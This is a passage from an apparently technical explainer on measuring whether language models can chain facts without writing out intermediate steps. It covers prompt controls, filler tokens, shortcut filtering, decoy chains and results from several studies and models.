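The models seem to have matched the question to whichever examples looked similar, mostly by their symbols. When they answered wrongly, they had often performed just one of the two operations, and as the prompt gained examples of the first operation, more of the answers were what that operation alone would give. When Liu and colleagues used unfamiliar symbols in the composed examples and the question, extra examples of a single operation made little difference.

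A prompt for Ann's question should therefore show solved examples of composed questions about other families, and the tester should ask the single hops in separate prompts. The harm may be smaller for Ann's question, because "parent" and "birthday" already have meanings and an asterisk does not.

Written steps did not reliably fix the problem. In a test with 30 examples per skill and two composed examples, Liu and colleagues added the intermediate result to each composed example. Accuracy rose for seven of the 12 models and fell for five. Some models wrote a correct first step and then made a mistake. One model correctly turned "* Grow Respect #" into "Shrink Disrespect #", where only the swap remained, but it then applied both operations and ended with "Respect Grow".

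They traced the difficulty to the learner not knowing which step an example belongs to, and worked out how much that knowledge is worth to an idealised learner. Suppose a task has T steps, each of which is one of N possible functions. A learner that treats the whole chain as one unknown function has N^T candidates to choose from. To keep its error rate at or below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see this many composed examples:

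(T ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Now let the learner know which step each single-skill example illustrates, and let the composed examples include the intermediate results. If any two candidate functions differ on more than a share ε of inputs, the learner can identify the whole chain from this many examples for each step:

(ln N + ln(T/δ)) / ε

With 100 possible functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, going from two steps to five raises the first number from 122 to 260 and the second only from 83 to 92. These are guarantees for an ideal learner, and a real model may need more or fewer examples. Liu and colleagues also proved that a learner that cannot distinguish the kinds of example will fail badly on some chains.

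They then labelled the steps for real models. Each example had numbered steps, with question marks in place of the missing ones, to show that "Dry Lie" to "Wet Stand" was the first half of a longer sequence. In the same test, labelled steps did better than prompts without written steps for 11 of the 12 models. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters rose from 80.8% to 87.2%, whereas unlabelled steps had lowered it to 77.6%.

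### Keeping the model from writing its steps

Testing latent composition requires the opposite precaution, because the model must not write "Bruno" at all. The simplest method is to ask for the answer alone, but models sometimes ignore the request. Greenblatt's post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, from December 2025, combined several methods to test models on maths problems. The prompt told the model to answer immediately with only a number and showed ten solved problems with bare answers. (Meaningless filler or a repeated question can raise accuracy without any written reasoning, as the next section explains.)

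Greenblatt also prefilled the reply for models that allowed it, writing the opening words for the model to continue from. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling as a way to skip preambles. If the reply already begins with "Answer:", a date is the natural next thing to write. For models that did not accept a prefilled reply, Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead. This is only a hint, because the model can still begin its reply differently.

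Many recent models reason in a separate block before their visible reply. With an openly available model, a tester can skip this step by prefilling an empty reasoning block and the start of the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) did this for forecasting questions. The tester can then read the probability of each possible answer from a single forward pass, so the model cannot write down intermediate steps. On 67% of the test questions, the forced answer matched the one the model gave most often when it was free to reason. The mismatches may be due to the lack of reasoning or to the unfamiliar format, and a low score on a composition test that forces answers this way would be ambiguous for the same reason.

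Researchers also cap the length of the reply, but a loose cap can still leave room for the model to write out the intermediate step. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gave reasoning models part of their own earlier reasoning and made them answer a multiple-choice question immediately. In one set-up, the testers sent a new request with reasoning switched off and allowed 48 tokens. In the other, they closed the reasoning block themselves, wrote "Answer:" and allowed four tokens, from which they took the first option letter. A reply such as "Ann's parent is Bruno, so 3 May" would fit within 48 tokens but not within four.

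Ariel and colleagues built a stricter baseline for comparing answers with and without reasoning. They opened the answer box for the model and allowed at most 16 more tokens. On two of the benchmarks, generation also stopped as soon as the model closed the box. On one of these two, another version allowed only tokens from the question's possible answers. This last restriction matters most for a two-hop question, because the model could otherwise write the intermediate answer before the final one inside the box, as in "Bruno, 3 May", using far fewer than 16 tokens.

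Some developers no longer offer these controls. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 controls when and how much it reasons, and returns an error if a user tries to switch reasoning off or prefill a reply. An outside tester can still ask for an immediate answer and show examples, then check whether the model reasoned anyway. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions immediately, getting 45 of them right, and reasons on the other 40. Discarding those 40 gives a score of 75%, and marking them wrong gives 45%. If the model had answered all 100 without reasoning, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 45% to 85%. The 75% is probably too high if the model tends to reason on harder questions.

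The check also relies on the tester seeing all the reasoning. Reasoning can't be turned off in Gemini 3 Pro, so the 60% score reported earlier came from prefilled replies, and any reply that arrived with reasoning counted as wrong. The requests went through an intermediary service, and if it sometimes dropped the reasoning before passing on the reply, a few answers that looked immediate came after reasoning.

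### Where the answer's first token starts

A test that uses only the model's next token also depends on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that their models tokenized numbers and words differently. After "A:", the number 99 took two tokens, a space and then "99", while the word "modern" took one, with the space included. They therefore ended the prompt with a space when the answer was a number and without one when it was a word. Otherwise, the most likely next token before a number would have been a space, which would not have shown whether the model had the answer.

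Answers longer than one token cause a different problem. Khandelwal and Pavlick represented each word or name by its first token when they looked inside the model. They left out cases like "modern" and its Spanish translation "moderno", which start with the same token, because the bridge and the final answer would have been indistinguishable. Years can cause a similar problem in an accuracy test. Some tokenizers split 1935 into "193" and "5", so checking only the first token would count an answer as correct if it had the right decade for Elvis Presley's birth but the wrong year.

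## Composing facts the model learned in pretraining

A tester can control the prompt to stop a model from writing the intermediate answer, "Bruno", before its final answer, but this doesn't establish that the model used it. When the facts come from pretraining, the tester also didn't choose what the model read. The training text may have contained the composed fact as well as its two parts, so the model could have recalled the answer without composing them.

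In the most recent results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, is far better at chaining stored facts than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester wrote 24 questions, most of them chains of several lookups, and told both models to give the answer as their first token. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 answers each model gave, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

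Four of the questions have the same chemical element as their answer, but each takes more steps to reach it than the last. The shortest starts from Belgrade, whose airport is named after an inventor. The model must count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the element with that atomic number. The second question replaces "Belgrade" with a description, the national capital farthest down the Danube. The third also describes the Danube, as the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth also describes Ulm, as Albert Einstein's birthplace.

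| Question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Each row repeats a single question, so the percentages measure how reliably a model answers that question, not how many such questions it can answer. A model can also be right by luck. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that lost track of the chain of facts and named an element with an atomic number in that range would be right about one time in seven. Astra's 4 successes in 20 on the longest question are not far above that rate, but its 31 in 50 on the Ulm question are far above it.

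Extra lookups did not always reduce accuracy. Astra named the right physicist every time when a question required identifying the grain used to make sake, and it still did when the question described sake as the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white. Sol scored 0% on the shorter version and 5% on the longer one.

Press reports describe Astra as a looped transformer, a network that sends its activations through the same layers more than once. If so, the model could retrieve a fact stored in an early layer on the next loop, which would help when it identifies the bridge entity too late to use it in a single pass. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence, not to looping.

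Astra's jump follows a slower rise across many kinds of task. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. They rated each question by how long a person needs to answer it. GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take about three minutes, and this length had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval 167 to 691 days). A rerun of 37 of the benchmarks on Astra gave a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the calculation assumes it would score zero on ten longer ones that do not exist yet. The benchmarks also cover mathematics, coding and puzzles, so composition is only a small part of the unwritten reasoning they measure.

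### How a model can skip the bridge

Suppose Ann were famous, and her encyclopaedia entry said that she was the daughter of Bruno, who was born on 3 May. A model that had read the entry many times could link Ann's parent directly to 3 May, without first identifying the parent as Bruno. It would then answer the composed question by recalling one stored fact, as it would for a single-hop question. Testing each hop separately would not reveal this, because the model would also learn both hops from the same entry.

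A model can also guess from the relation alone. Yang and colleagues, who wrote the "Superstition" question, later gave the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, so a model that ignored Johansson would have a good chance of being right. Johansson is also American, and many pages mention her and the United States together. A right answer is therefore very weak evidence that the model worked out the year.

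Some questions that look like two-hop questions may need only one lookup. "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" seems to have Andrew Johnson as its bridge, but writers so often introduce presidents by number that "17th US president" is nearly another name for him. The model may convert the phrase to Johnson as it reads, much as it joins the pieces of a long word, and then need to look up only the birthday. Greenblatt left such questions out of the data set whose results appear in the first section for this reason. "The 35th state to join the union" is a less familiar description of West Virginia and should require a real lookup. The flag in the sake question may also work like a name, which would explain why it did not make the question harder for Astra.

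A name in the question can also give away the bridge. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Technion – Israel Institute of Technology is located can find the country in the institute's full name instead of recalling it.

### Filtering the questions

Yang and colleagues tried to rule out these shortcuts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), which introduced a question set called SOCRATES. They chose suitable relations and facts, then removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training, as well as those a model could guess.

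Choosing the right relations removes many shortcuts before anyone checks a single question. If a question goes from a person to their country of birth and then to its capital, biographies will often mention the answer, because many people were born in a capital or moved to one. A biography is unlikely to mention the answer if the question goes from a person to their year of birth and then to an event of that year.

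Some pairs will still have appeared together by chance, as Johansson and the United States have, so the tester also has to check individual questions. The filter removes a question if x and the answer *might* have appeared together, because the tester usually cannot search the models' training data to find out.

Even if a question passes the co-occurrence check, a model may still get it right by guessing or by a partial match. The answer may be the most common one for its relation, such as the United States for an Olympic host, or the question may share part of a name with the answer. Yang and colleagues removed these cases too.

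Filtering can change the measured gap considerably. In the invented example from earlier, the model knew both hops of 600 chains and composed 360 of them, a gap of 40%. Suppose x and the answer appear together in public text for 200 of the chains, and the model gets 180 of these right. After the filter removes them, the model gets 180 of the remaining 400 right, and the gap rises to 55%. Shortcuts may not account for the whole 15-point increase. Pairs that appear together tend to involve famous people, whose facts a model also recalls more reliably, so the remaining chains would be harder even for a model that never takes a shortcut.

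Models still composed some facts after the filter was applied. Yang and colleagues report latent composability, which is 100% minus the compositionality gap. The best of the 2024 models they tested reached 80% when the bridge was a country, but 5% when it was a year.

The same models did clearly better when they could write out the steps, so they had the facts that the year questions needed and could combine them in writing. Without writing out the steps, they mostly could not find the year in time to use it. Years may be harder than countries because a country is closely tied to the people and places in it, and text about them often mentions it, while a year is linked to a vast number of unrelated people and events. Years are also numbers, which tokenizers may split into pieces.

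This contrast makes any overall score hard to interpret, because the score depends on the mix of questions. A model with exactly these two success rates would compose 42.5% of the questions in a test split evenly between countries and years, but 72.5% if nine questions in ten went through a country. Many of the questions in Press and colleagues' Compositional Celebrities go through a country, so a gap measured on that dataset probably understates how badly the same models would do with other bridges.

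### Chains through numbers

Greenblatt instead chose chains whose ends are unrelated, so that few questions would need filtering out. A number connects the facts in each chain. For example, Tesla's age at death is also radon's atomic number, but writers have little reason to mention both facts in one document.

Each chain begins with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which someone died, or the number of seats that a US state has in the House of Representatives. A second template uses that number to pick out an element, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America title in the year 1900 plus the number. Further templates go from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, and from a prizewinner to the day or year of their birth. One three-hop question asks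 on what day of the month the physics laureate of the year "1900 + the atomic number of iodine" was born. Iodine's atomic number is 53, Frits Zernike won in 1953, and he was born on 16 July, so the answer is 16.

Greenblatt gave each template many possible answers, so that always choosing the most likely one would score below 5%, and did the same for the intermediate values. No chain uses the same kind of template twice, which rules out questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to oxygen's atomic number?" Greenblatt used only prize years with a single winner. No chain continues past a Miss America winner, because models are less likely to have memorised these winners' birthdays.

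Greenblatt also checked that a model could answer the questions when it had time to reason. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full chains when it could reason in writing. When a model this strong answers immediately and gets it wrong, it has therefore usually failed to compose the facts. A weaker model such as GPT-4 may also miss some questions because it doesn't know the facts, since the scores aren't limited to questions whose hops the model knows.

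| Model, answering immediately | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with a count to 300 after the question | 60% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without it | 46% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4, with the count | 31% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4, without it | 17% | 5% |
| GPT-4, in its best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four hops. Progress between releases was also uneven, with Opus 4 doing better than the newer Opus 4.5.

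A constant risk of failure at each link would not produce such a sudden drop. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions right. If it also got each further link right 60% of the time, it should have scored 36% on three hops and about 22% on four. It scored 34% on three hops but almost nothing on four. This looks more like a model running out of layers than one making independent mistakes, though the comparison is loose because the mix of templates differs between chain lengths.

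The near-chance score on four hops also makes it less likely that Gemini 3 Pro was writing out reasoning that the tester couldn't see. Such reasoning would have made the four-hop questions easy, so the model probably didn't use it on many of them. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated Gemini's scores.

Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. Greenblatt built an easier set of two-hop questions from better-known facts. It kept only the templates about elements and about states joining the union, and dropped the questions about seats in state legislatures. Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, which nearly erased Gemini's lead. Greenblatt suggested, with low confidence, that Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won which award, which would not help on the easier set. Changing the questions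 also changed the solved examples in the prompt, which may instead explain Gemini's drop.

Most of these chains had a year or a number as the bridge, so they resemble the type on which the best models of 2024 composed only 5%. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% is therefore a real advance, even though the two tests use different questions and counting methods.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

The count to 300 in the table is an example of filler, which is text that follows the question and carries no information about it. The model can't write an intermediate answer in the filler because the tester fixes every token in advance. But the network runs all its layers at each filler position, and each position can use what the layers computed at earlier ones. Filler therefore gives the model more positions to compute at but no more layers, so the longest possible sequence of dependent steps stays the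 same.

On that account, filler should help most with work that a model can do in parallel, but it also helped with chains. Scores nearly doubled for Opus 4 on two hops, from 17% to 31%, and for Gemini 3 Pro on three hops, from 18% to 34%. Perhaps the extra positions help because a model that fails to recall a fact at one position can recall it at another.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that earlier work found no benefit from filler for models released before 2024. It also reports that filler raised Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition maths. GPT-6 Astra gains more. On competition problems that it solved 77.1% of the time without filler, a count to 500 added 12.4 points, and a count to 1,000 added about as much.

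Filler might work simply by giving the model a cue that the question is hard and that the tester expects a careful answer. A reader of Greenblatt's maths post raised this possibility and suggested describing the numbers as distractors meant to give the model a chance to forget the problem. Greenblatt tried several framings of the filler on Opus 4.5, and they made almost no difference.

More direct evidence comes from *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which examined two openly available models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on fact retrieval, combining numbers in parallel and manipulating strings of text. As a model reads, it stores results for each position, and later positions look these up. When the experimenters replaced the stored results at one question's filler dots with those from another question, the models gave the other question's answer. The stored results at the dots therefore contained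 at least part of what the models had computed about the question.

Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler, and five copies seemed best for Anthropic's models. Repetition may help by making up for an inconvenient word order. In "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", the words about elements come before Tesla, but a second copy repeats them after Tesla, so the model can process them with the age already worked out.

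Repeating the question can also take the place of solved examples. On a set of addition questions about stored facts, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with neither examples nor repeats. With five copies of the question and no examples, it scored 84.7%, within about a point of its score with both examples and repeats. Greenblatt had no explanation for this.

### Facts looked up in parallel

Those addition questions help to show which part of composition is hard. To add Euler's age at death to the atomic number of uranium, a model needs two independent facts, so it can look up both at the same depth and add them later. But to name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, it must finish the first lookup before starting the second.

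In January 2023, AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to compose facts without writing out the steps. He posted two questions on the prediction market Manifold, to be settled by 2026. One asked for the sum of Euler's age at death and the atomic number of uranium (76 + 92 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The other asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts.

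Greenblatt wrote many more questions of each kind, and they show the same pattern.

| Question | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Name the element whose atomic number is the sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.5 received each question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro received it once with a count to 300. Both models can easily turn a number into an element when the number is given. Having to find the sum first lowers their scores by 78 points in one case and 53 in the other. The lookup also requires an exact total, so a rough estimate of the sum doesn't help.

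Models often come close to the right total. On sums of six facts, three-quarters of Gemini's answers were within ten of the right total, which was typically close to 300. Its answers tended to be too low, especially with three or four facts, possibly because it sometimes left one out. Models did better on sums of several facts than on chains with the same number of hops, but by less than Greenblatt had expected. Depth is therefore probably not the only limit. Models also have trouble recalling several facts at once, even when no fact depends on another.

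Recall also matters when facts are chained, since Opus 4.5 answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly when the prompt supplied a lookup table for each hop and repeated the problem.

### What the filters cannot rule out

None of the developers of these leading models publishes its training data. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that outsiders cannot diagnose why composition fails in such models. Outsiders have the same difficulty explaining why it succeeds. A tester can search public web text for pages that mention both x and the answer, but the search misses private text that the developer bought or generated. It also finds pages that the model never read, which leads the tester to discard good questions.

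Test questions can become training data, so Greenblatt removed the question files from the public code and asked people not to post them. Ward and colleagues also keep their questions private. When GPT-6 Astra scored far above the trend, its tester at first suspected that OpenAI had trained on problems from existing tests. Newly invented questions made this much less likely, although a model could still have seen part of a chain already composed in training.

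An outsider also can't tell how many hops a question takes for a given model. Greenblatt judged by eye which phrases were familiar enough to work as names. Many lists have a heading like "the 1953 physics laureate", so for some models that phrase may be little harder to resolve than "the 17th US president". A chain that Greenblatt counted as three hops would then be closer to two. The scores would therefore overstate the multi-hop ability of models trained on more such lists, even if those models took no shortcut from one end of the chain to the other.

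The hardest possibility to exclude is that two-hop success depends on what the model has read about the bridge. Karmim and colleagues could study this because they wrote all the training text. They invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy, and attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They trained small networks on everyone's biography but added composed facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only one group. Nobody in that group was a friend or enemy of anyone outside it. After further training on composed questions, the best recipe reached 76% accuracy on two-hop questions about group members left out of that further training. For people outside the group, two-hop accuracy was 1% to 2% under every recipe, although the network trained with the best recipe answered 82% of single-hop questions about them correctly.

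A filter like the one behind SOCRATES checks whether x and the answer appear together. It would not detect that a model could get from "Superstition" to Stevie Wonder's mother because it had often read about him as "the singer of" some song, followed by a fact about him. Such a model would be using the bridge rather than a shortcut, but it would still fail on people whom no writer had described this way. The networks here were small, with at most 774 million weights, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that are merely near each other in long documents could have the same effect as composed examples.

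Writers often describe well-known people and places through other people and places, so the chains that are easiest to build from pretraining facts are also the ones most likely to appear already composed in the training text. Chains through numbers reduce this problem, since few writers identify radon as the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death. The problem remains in later hops, because "the winner in 1953" is an ordinary way to introduce a person. Balesni and colleagues used invented facts to keep pretraining from affecting the result at all.

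## Composing facts stated in the prompt

A tester can use invented facts without training the model on them by stating them in the prompt. However, a correct answer may not show that the model combined the facts. For example, if the prompt states only that Ann's parent is Bruno and that Bruno's birthday is 3 May, a model can give the birthday of Ann's parent by copying the only date in the text.

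Decoys prevent a model from answering correctly just by picking the only date in the prompt. If the prompt also states that Cleo's parent is Dario and that Dario's birthday is 9 October, a model that picks a date at random is right half the time. With 16 decoy families, it is right one time in 17. The decoys have to use the same relations as the real chain, because a sentence about Cleo's employer, for example, would lengthen the prompt but leave 3 May as the only date.

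If the other facts in the prompt are about separate families, a model can still find the answer by following the names and ignoring the relations, because only one date connects to Ann. Suppose the prompt adds that Bruno's friend is Elif and gives Elif's birthday. Two dates now connect to Ann, so the model has to use the relations to tell her parent's birthday from that of her parent's friend. *CRiT-QA* (2026), a test built on altered facts, has decoys that branch off in this way. For a chain of N hops, it adds N decoy chains, each of which leaves the correct chain at a different hop.

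A model can also use chain length to guess the answer. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a network on short programs in which a variable's value may be several assignments away. For example, w = j, j = k and k = 2 together make w equal to 2. If the question usually concerned the longest chain, the network could report the value at the end of that chain without tracing anything. The program generator therefore makes long decoy chains more likely. It chooses which chain to extend with probability proportional to the cube of the chain's length, so a chain of three assignments is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one.

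Shuffling the sentences guards against a model answering with the date nearest Ann's name, but it also changes how hard the question is. *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* (2024) tested two-, three- and four-hop questions with only the documents needed for each answer, in every possible order, and found that accuracy depended significantly on the order. If Bruno's birthday comes before the statement that Bruno is Ann's parent, nothing the model has read by then marks the date as important. Repeating the whole context helps because the second copy of the birthday comes after the first copy of that statement.

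The distance between the two facts also matters. When Meng and colleagues inserted extra documents between the two needed to answer a question, F1 scores fell, and documents on the same topic lowered them more than irrelevant ones did. They ran this test only on questions that the model had answered correctly despite getting a sub-question wrong, where its grasp of the reasoning chain was probably already weak.

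### Three birth years and one question

Allen-Zhu's birth-year test is close to the smallest possible two-hop test with decoys. Three sentences give the birth years of three people, and three more each introduce a new person born in the same year as one of the first three. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence about the birth year of one of the new people. The test uses random full names and three different random years from 1950 to 2009, and the whole text is about 100 tokens long.

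The order of the sentences is fixed, with the birth years first, and the question is always about the first of the new people. A random pairing decides which of the three years is correct, so a model that always copies the nearest year, or the first one, is right a third of the time. The model may write up to ten tokens, and its answer counts as correct if it contains the right year. Each score comes from 1,000 prompts.

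Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion weights. Some were Transformers, the standard design, in which each position in the text can draw on every earlier position. The others were linear models, which compress the text into a running memory of fixed size. All the designs almost always found a directly stated year in a short prompt. On the two-hop question, every design except the 8B Transformers scored within five percentage points of 33.3%, the score for guessing.

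The 8B Transformers reached about 50%. The earlier correction for guessing gives (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or composition on about 25% of the questions. The sampling error on 1,000 prompts is under two percentage points, so these models were certainly not just guessing among all three years. But a model could also score 50% without composing, by ruling out one wrong year each time and guessing between the other two.

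Allen-Zhu then interleaved the six sentences with 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. The advantage of the 8B Transformers mostly disappeared, although Transformers of every size still found a directly stated year at least 99.5% of the time. The extra text therefore impaired only their ability to combine lookups. Linear models' accuracy on single lookups fell to 72.5% in the worst case, so their wrong two-hop answers could come from either a failed lookup or a failure to combine the facts.

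Allen-Zhu tried adding three worked examples to the prompt and, separately, removing the instruction that explained the two kinds of statement. Neither change made a noticeable difference. Networks that mixed attention (the looking-back operation) with linear layers also failed to answer two-hop questions reliably.

The wording of the question may explain why the models picked a random year. The unfinished sentence ends with "was born in the year of", and the same phrase comes before each of the three stated years. A model that continues a text by copying what followed the same words earlier has three equally good matches. To do better, it has to use the name in the question, which otherwise appears only in a sentence with no year.

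### One decoy halves the probability

Base models from other developers behave much the same way. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote six templates about families, places, languages, species and time zones. One template states that a species belongs to a genus and the genus to a family, then ends with a sentence that the model must complete with the species' family. They filled the templates with randomly chosen names, mostly invented ones for the places and species, and measured the probability the model gave to the first token of the right answer.

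Llama 2 7B answered well when the prompt held a single chain of facts. Adding one decoy chain halved the probability of the right answer in every topic. With five chains, the right ending was about as probable as any particular wrong one. The model did not answer with a genus when asked for a family, so it was choosing among the chains' endings, but it failed to match the species in the question to the right ending.

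A few of the invented names carry hints. For example, "Dranthidae" has the suffix zoologists use for families, but the random assignment can make it a species. Such hints could add some noise to the species template, but they cannot explain the overall result, because the fall was about the same in the templates without them.

Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results with one decoy. With more decoys, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 put more probability on the right ending than Llama 2 did, and OLMo put less. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's 8B models. More pretraining therefore seems to help models of this size a little, without making the skill reliable.

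Guo and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B further on 1,000 prompts, each with one real chain and one decoy. Afterwards it gave the right answer with high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. This result fits a model that has learned to follow the links, which works with any number of decoys. A model that had only learned a cue for choosing between two endings would probably have struggled with five.

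### How a small network learns to follow the links

Guo and colleagues predicted that result from a much smaller network, whose workings they could trace completely. It had three layers, each with a single attention head, a unit that looks back through the text. Each prompt used symbols from a set of 30 and contained five two-hop chains, written as pairs such as "Ann Bruno" and "Bruno 3-May". The prompt ended with one symbol, and the network had to produce the end of that symbol's chain. Pairs from different chains could be mixed together, but the first pair in a chain always came before the second. Each prompt reassigned the symbols, so memorising chains would not help.

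After 400 training steps, the network was picking one of the five endings at random. After about 800 steps, accuracy jumped to almost 100%.

In both phases, the first layer copies the first symbol in each pair one place forward, to the position of the second. Bruno's position in "Ann Bruno" then encodes that Ann came before it, and the position of 3 May encodes that Bruno came before it.

In the guessing phase, the second symbol of every pair also collects the first symbols of all the earlier pairs. The final position then adds up contributions from all the second symbols equally. Each second symbol raises its own score and lowers the scores of the first symbols it has collected. Being the second symbol of one pair raises Bruno's score, being the first symbol of another lowers it, and the two effects cancel. A date is never the first symbol of a pair, so only the dates keep high scores. The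 network can therefore find the five endings without connecting any of them to Ann.

After the jump, the network follows the chain in two lookups.

1. In the second layer, the final position, which holds Ann, searches for the position with a note that Ann came before it. It finds Bruno and copies him.
2. In the third layer, the final position searches for the note that Bruno came before, and finds 3 May.

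Each hop takes one layer after the first, so a chain of k hops needs k + 1 layers. Theorists had proposed another method, in which the position of 3 May looks up Ann before the question arrives. Repeating that step lets the number of layers grow only with the logarithm of k. For two hops, both methods need three layers, and the network learned the one that follows the chain from its start.

Why does the skill appear so suddenly? Guo and colleagues reduced the network to three numbers: the strength of the copying step (α), of the first lookup (β) and of the second lookup (γ). The share of attention that each step puts on the right place is then

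w₁ = S(α, N), w₂ = S(βw₁, 2N), w₃ = S(γw₁w₂, 2N), where S(u, M) = eᵘ/(eᵘ + M)

and N is the prompt length, 23. At the start of training, all three strengths are zero, so w₁ is 1/24, or about 4%, and w₂ is 1/47, or about 2%. The second lookup depends on γ multiplied by both shares, which is less than a thousandth of γ. Strengthening it changes almost nothing until the other two steps work. In the reduced model, the error stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then collapsed. The slow early progress of the full network was missing, which supports the view that learning to guess had produced it.

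The same dependence may explain why models with seven or eight billion parameters still guess after pretraining. Guessing among the plausible endings lowers the training loss early, while following the links doesn't lower it until the model has learned every step. Ordinary web text probably contains few passages that require following the links.

### Facts in the prompt compared with facts in the weights

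Larger models do far better with facts from the prompt. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same chains of facts, either stated in the prompt or recalled from memory. They built the chains from random walks through Wikidata along 30 relations that each have a single answer, such as director, founder and birth year, and kept 200 chains for each length from one to six hops. To block shortcuts, they dropped any chain in which two non-adjacent entities were directly linked in Wikidata or an entity's name appeared inside the name of an earlier entity.

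They gave three openly available models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, the questions in three conditions, always with reasoning switched off.

- **Prompt only.** The prompt stated the chain's facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations.
- **Memory only.** The model received no facts. Each model's score covered only the chains whose single hops it could answer.
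- **Both.** The prompt stated the facts under their real names, among 16 decoy chains of real facts.

When the prompt stated the facts, all three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions correctly, and none exceeded 12% on questions with four or more hops.

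Accuracy from the prompt then fell quickly. Kimi, the best of the three, scored 99% with three hops, 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six. A model that picked one of the 17 endings at random would score about 6%. DeepSeek had fallen to that level by five hops and Nemotron by six.

Kimi kept 82% of its accuracy going from three hops to four, 72% from four to five, and only 50% from five to six. A fixed chance of a mistake at each hop would make these percentages roughly equal, so the decline looks more like reaching a limit on depth, as with Gemini 3 Pro on chains from memory. But the prompts also grew, from 34 facts for seventeen two-hop chains to 102 for seventeen six-hop chains. A test that always stated 102 facts but varied the length of the chains would separate the effect of depth from that of prompt length.

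On two-hop questions, models do 36 to 63 points better when the facts are in the prompt than when they must recall them from memory. This gap is too large for the usual measurement problems to explain. Yu and colleagues found, on smaller models, that checking each hop only once overstated composition failure by at most 10 points. The location of the second fact is a likelier cause. A Transformer can attend to the prompt in every layer, so once it has identified Bruno, it can look up his birthday in any later layer. A fact stored in the weights may be in layers that the forward pass has already gone through. The prompt also limits the possible answers to 17, while recall from memory has no such limit.

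### Why real names helped so much

At six hops, the models scored 36% to 71% when the prompt used real names, compared with 4% to 29% for invented names and 2% to 6% from memory alone. Two independent chances to answer correctly, one from the prompt and one from memory, would not explain the higher scores with real names. Even a model that had both the best score with invented names (29%) and the best score from memory (6%), and that needed only one source to succeed, would score 1 − (0.71 × 0.94), or about 33%, which is below the lowest score with real names.

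A model could be using both the prompt and its memory, relying on one at hops where the other fails. If it loses its place in the prompt at the fourth hop, for example, it may recall that fact from memory and return to the prompt for the fifth.

Real names may also let a model rule out wrong endings without following the chain. A chain that starts from a French novel is more likely to end with a French city than a Brazilian one, and a model that has learned this can discard many of the 16 decoys. The Wikidata filter removes direct links between entities but leaves these looser associations. Detkov and colleagues used invented names in the prompt-only condition to prevent them. I would therefore treat the 36% to 71% as evidence that familiar names help, but only weak evidence that models can follow six links.

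### Naming a node two steps away

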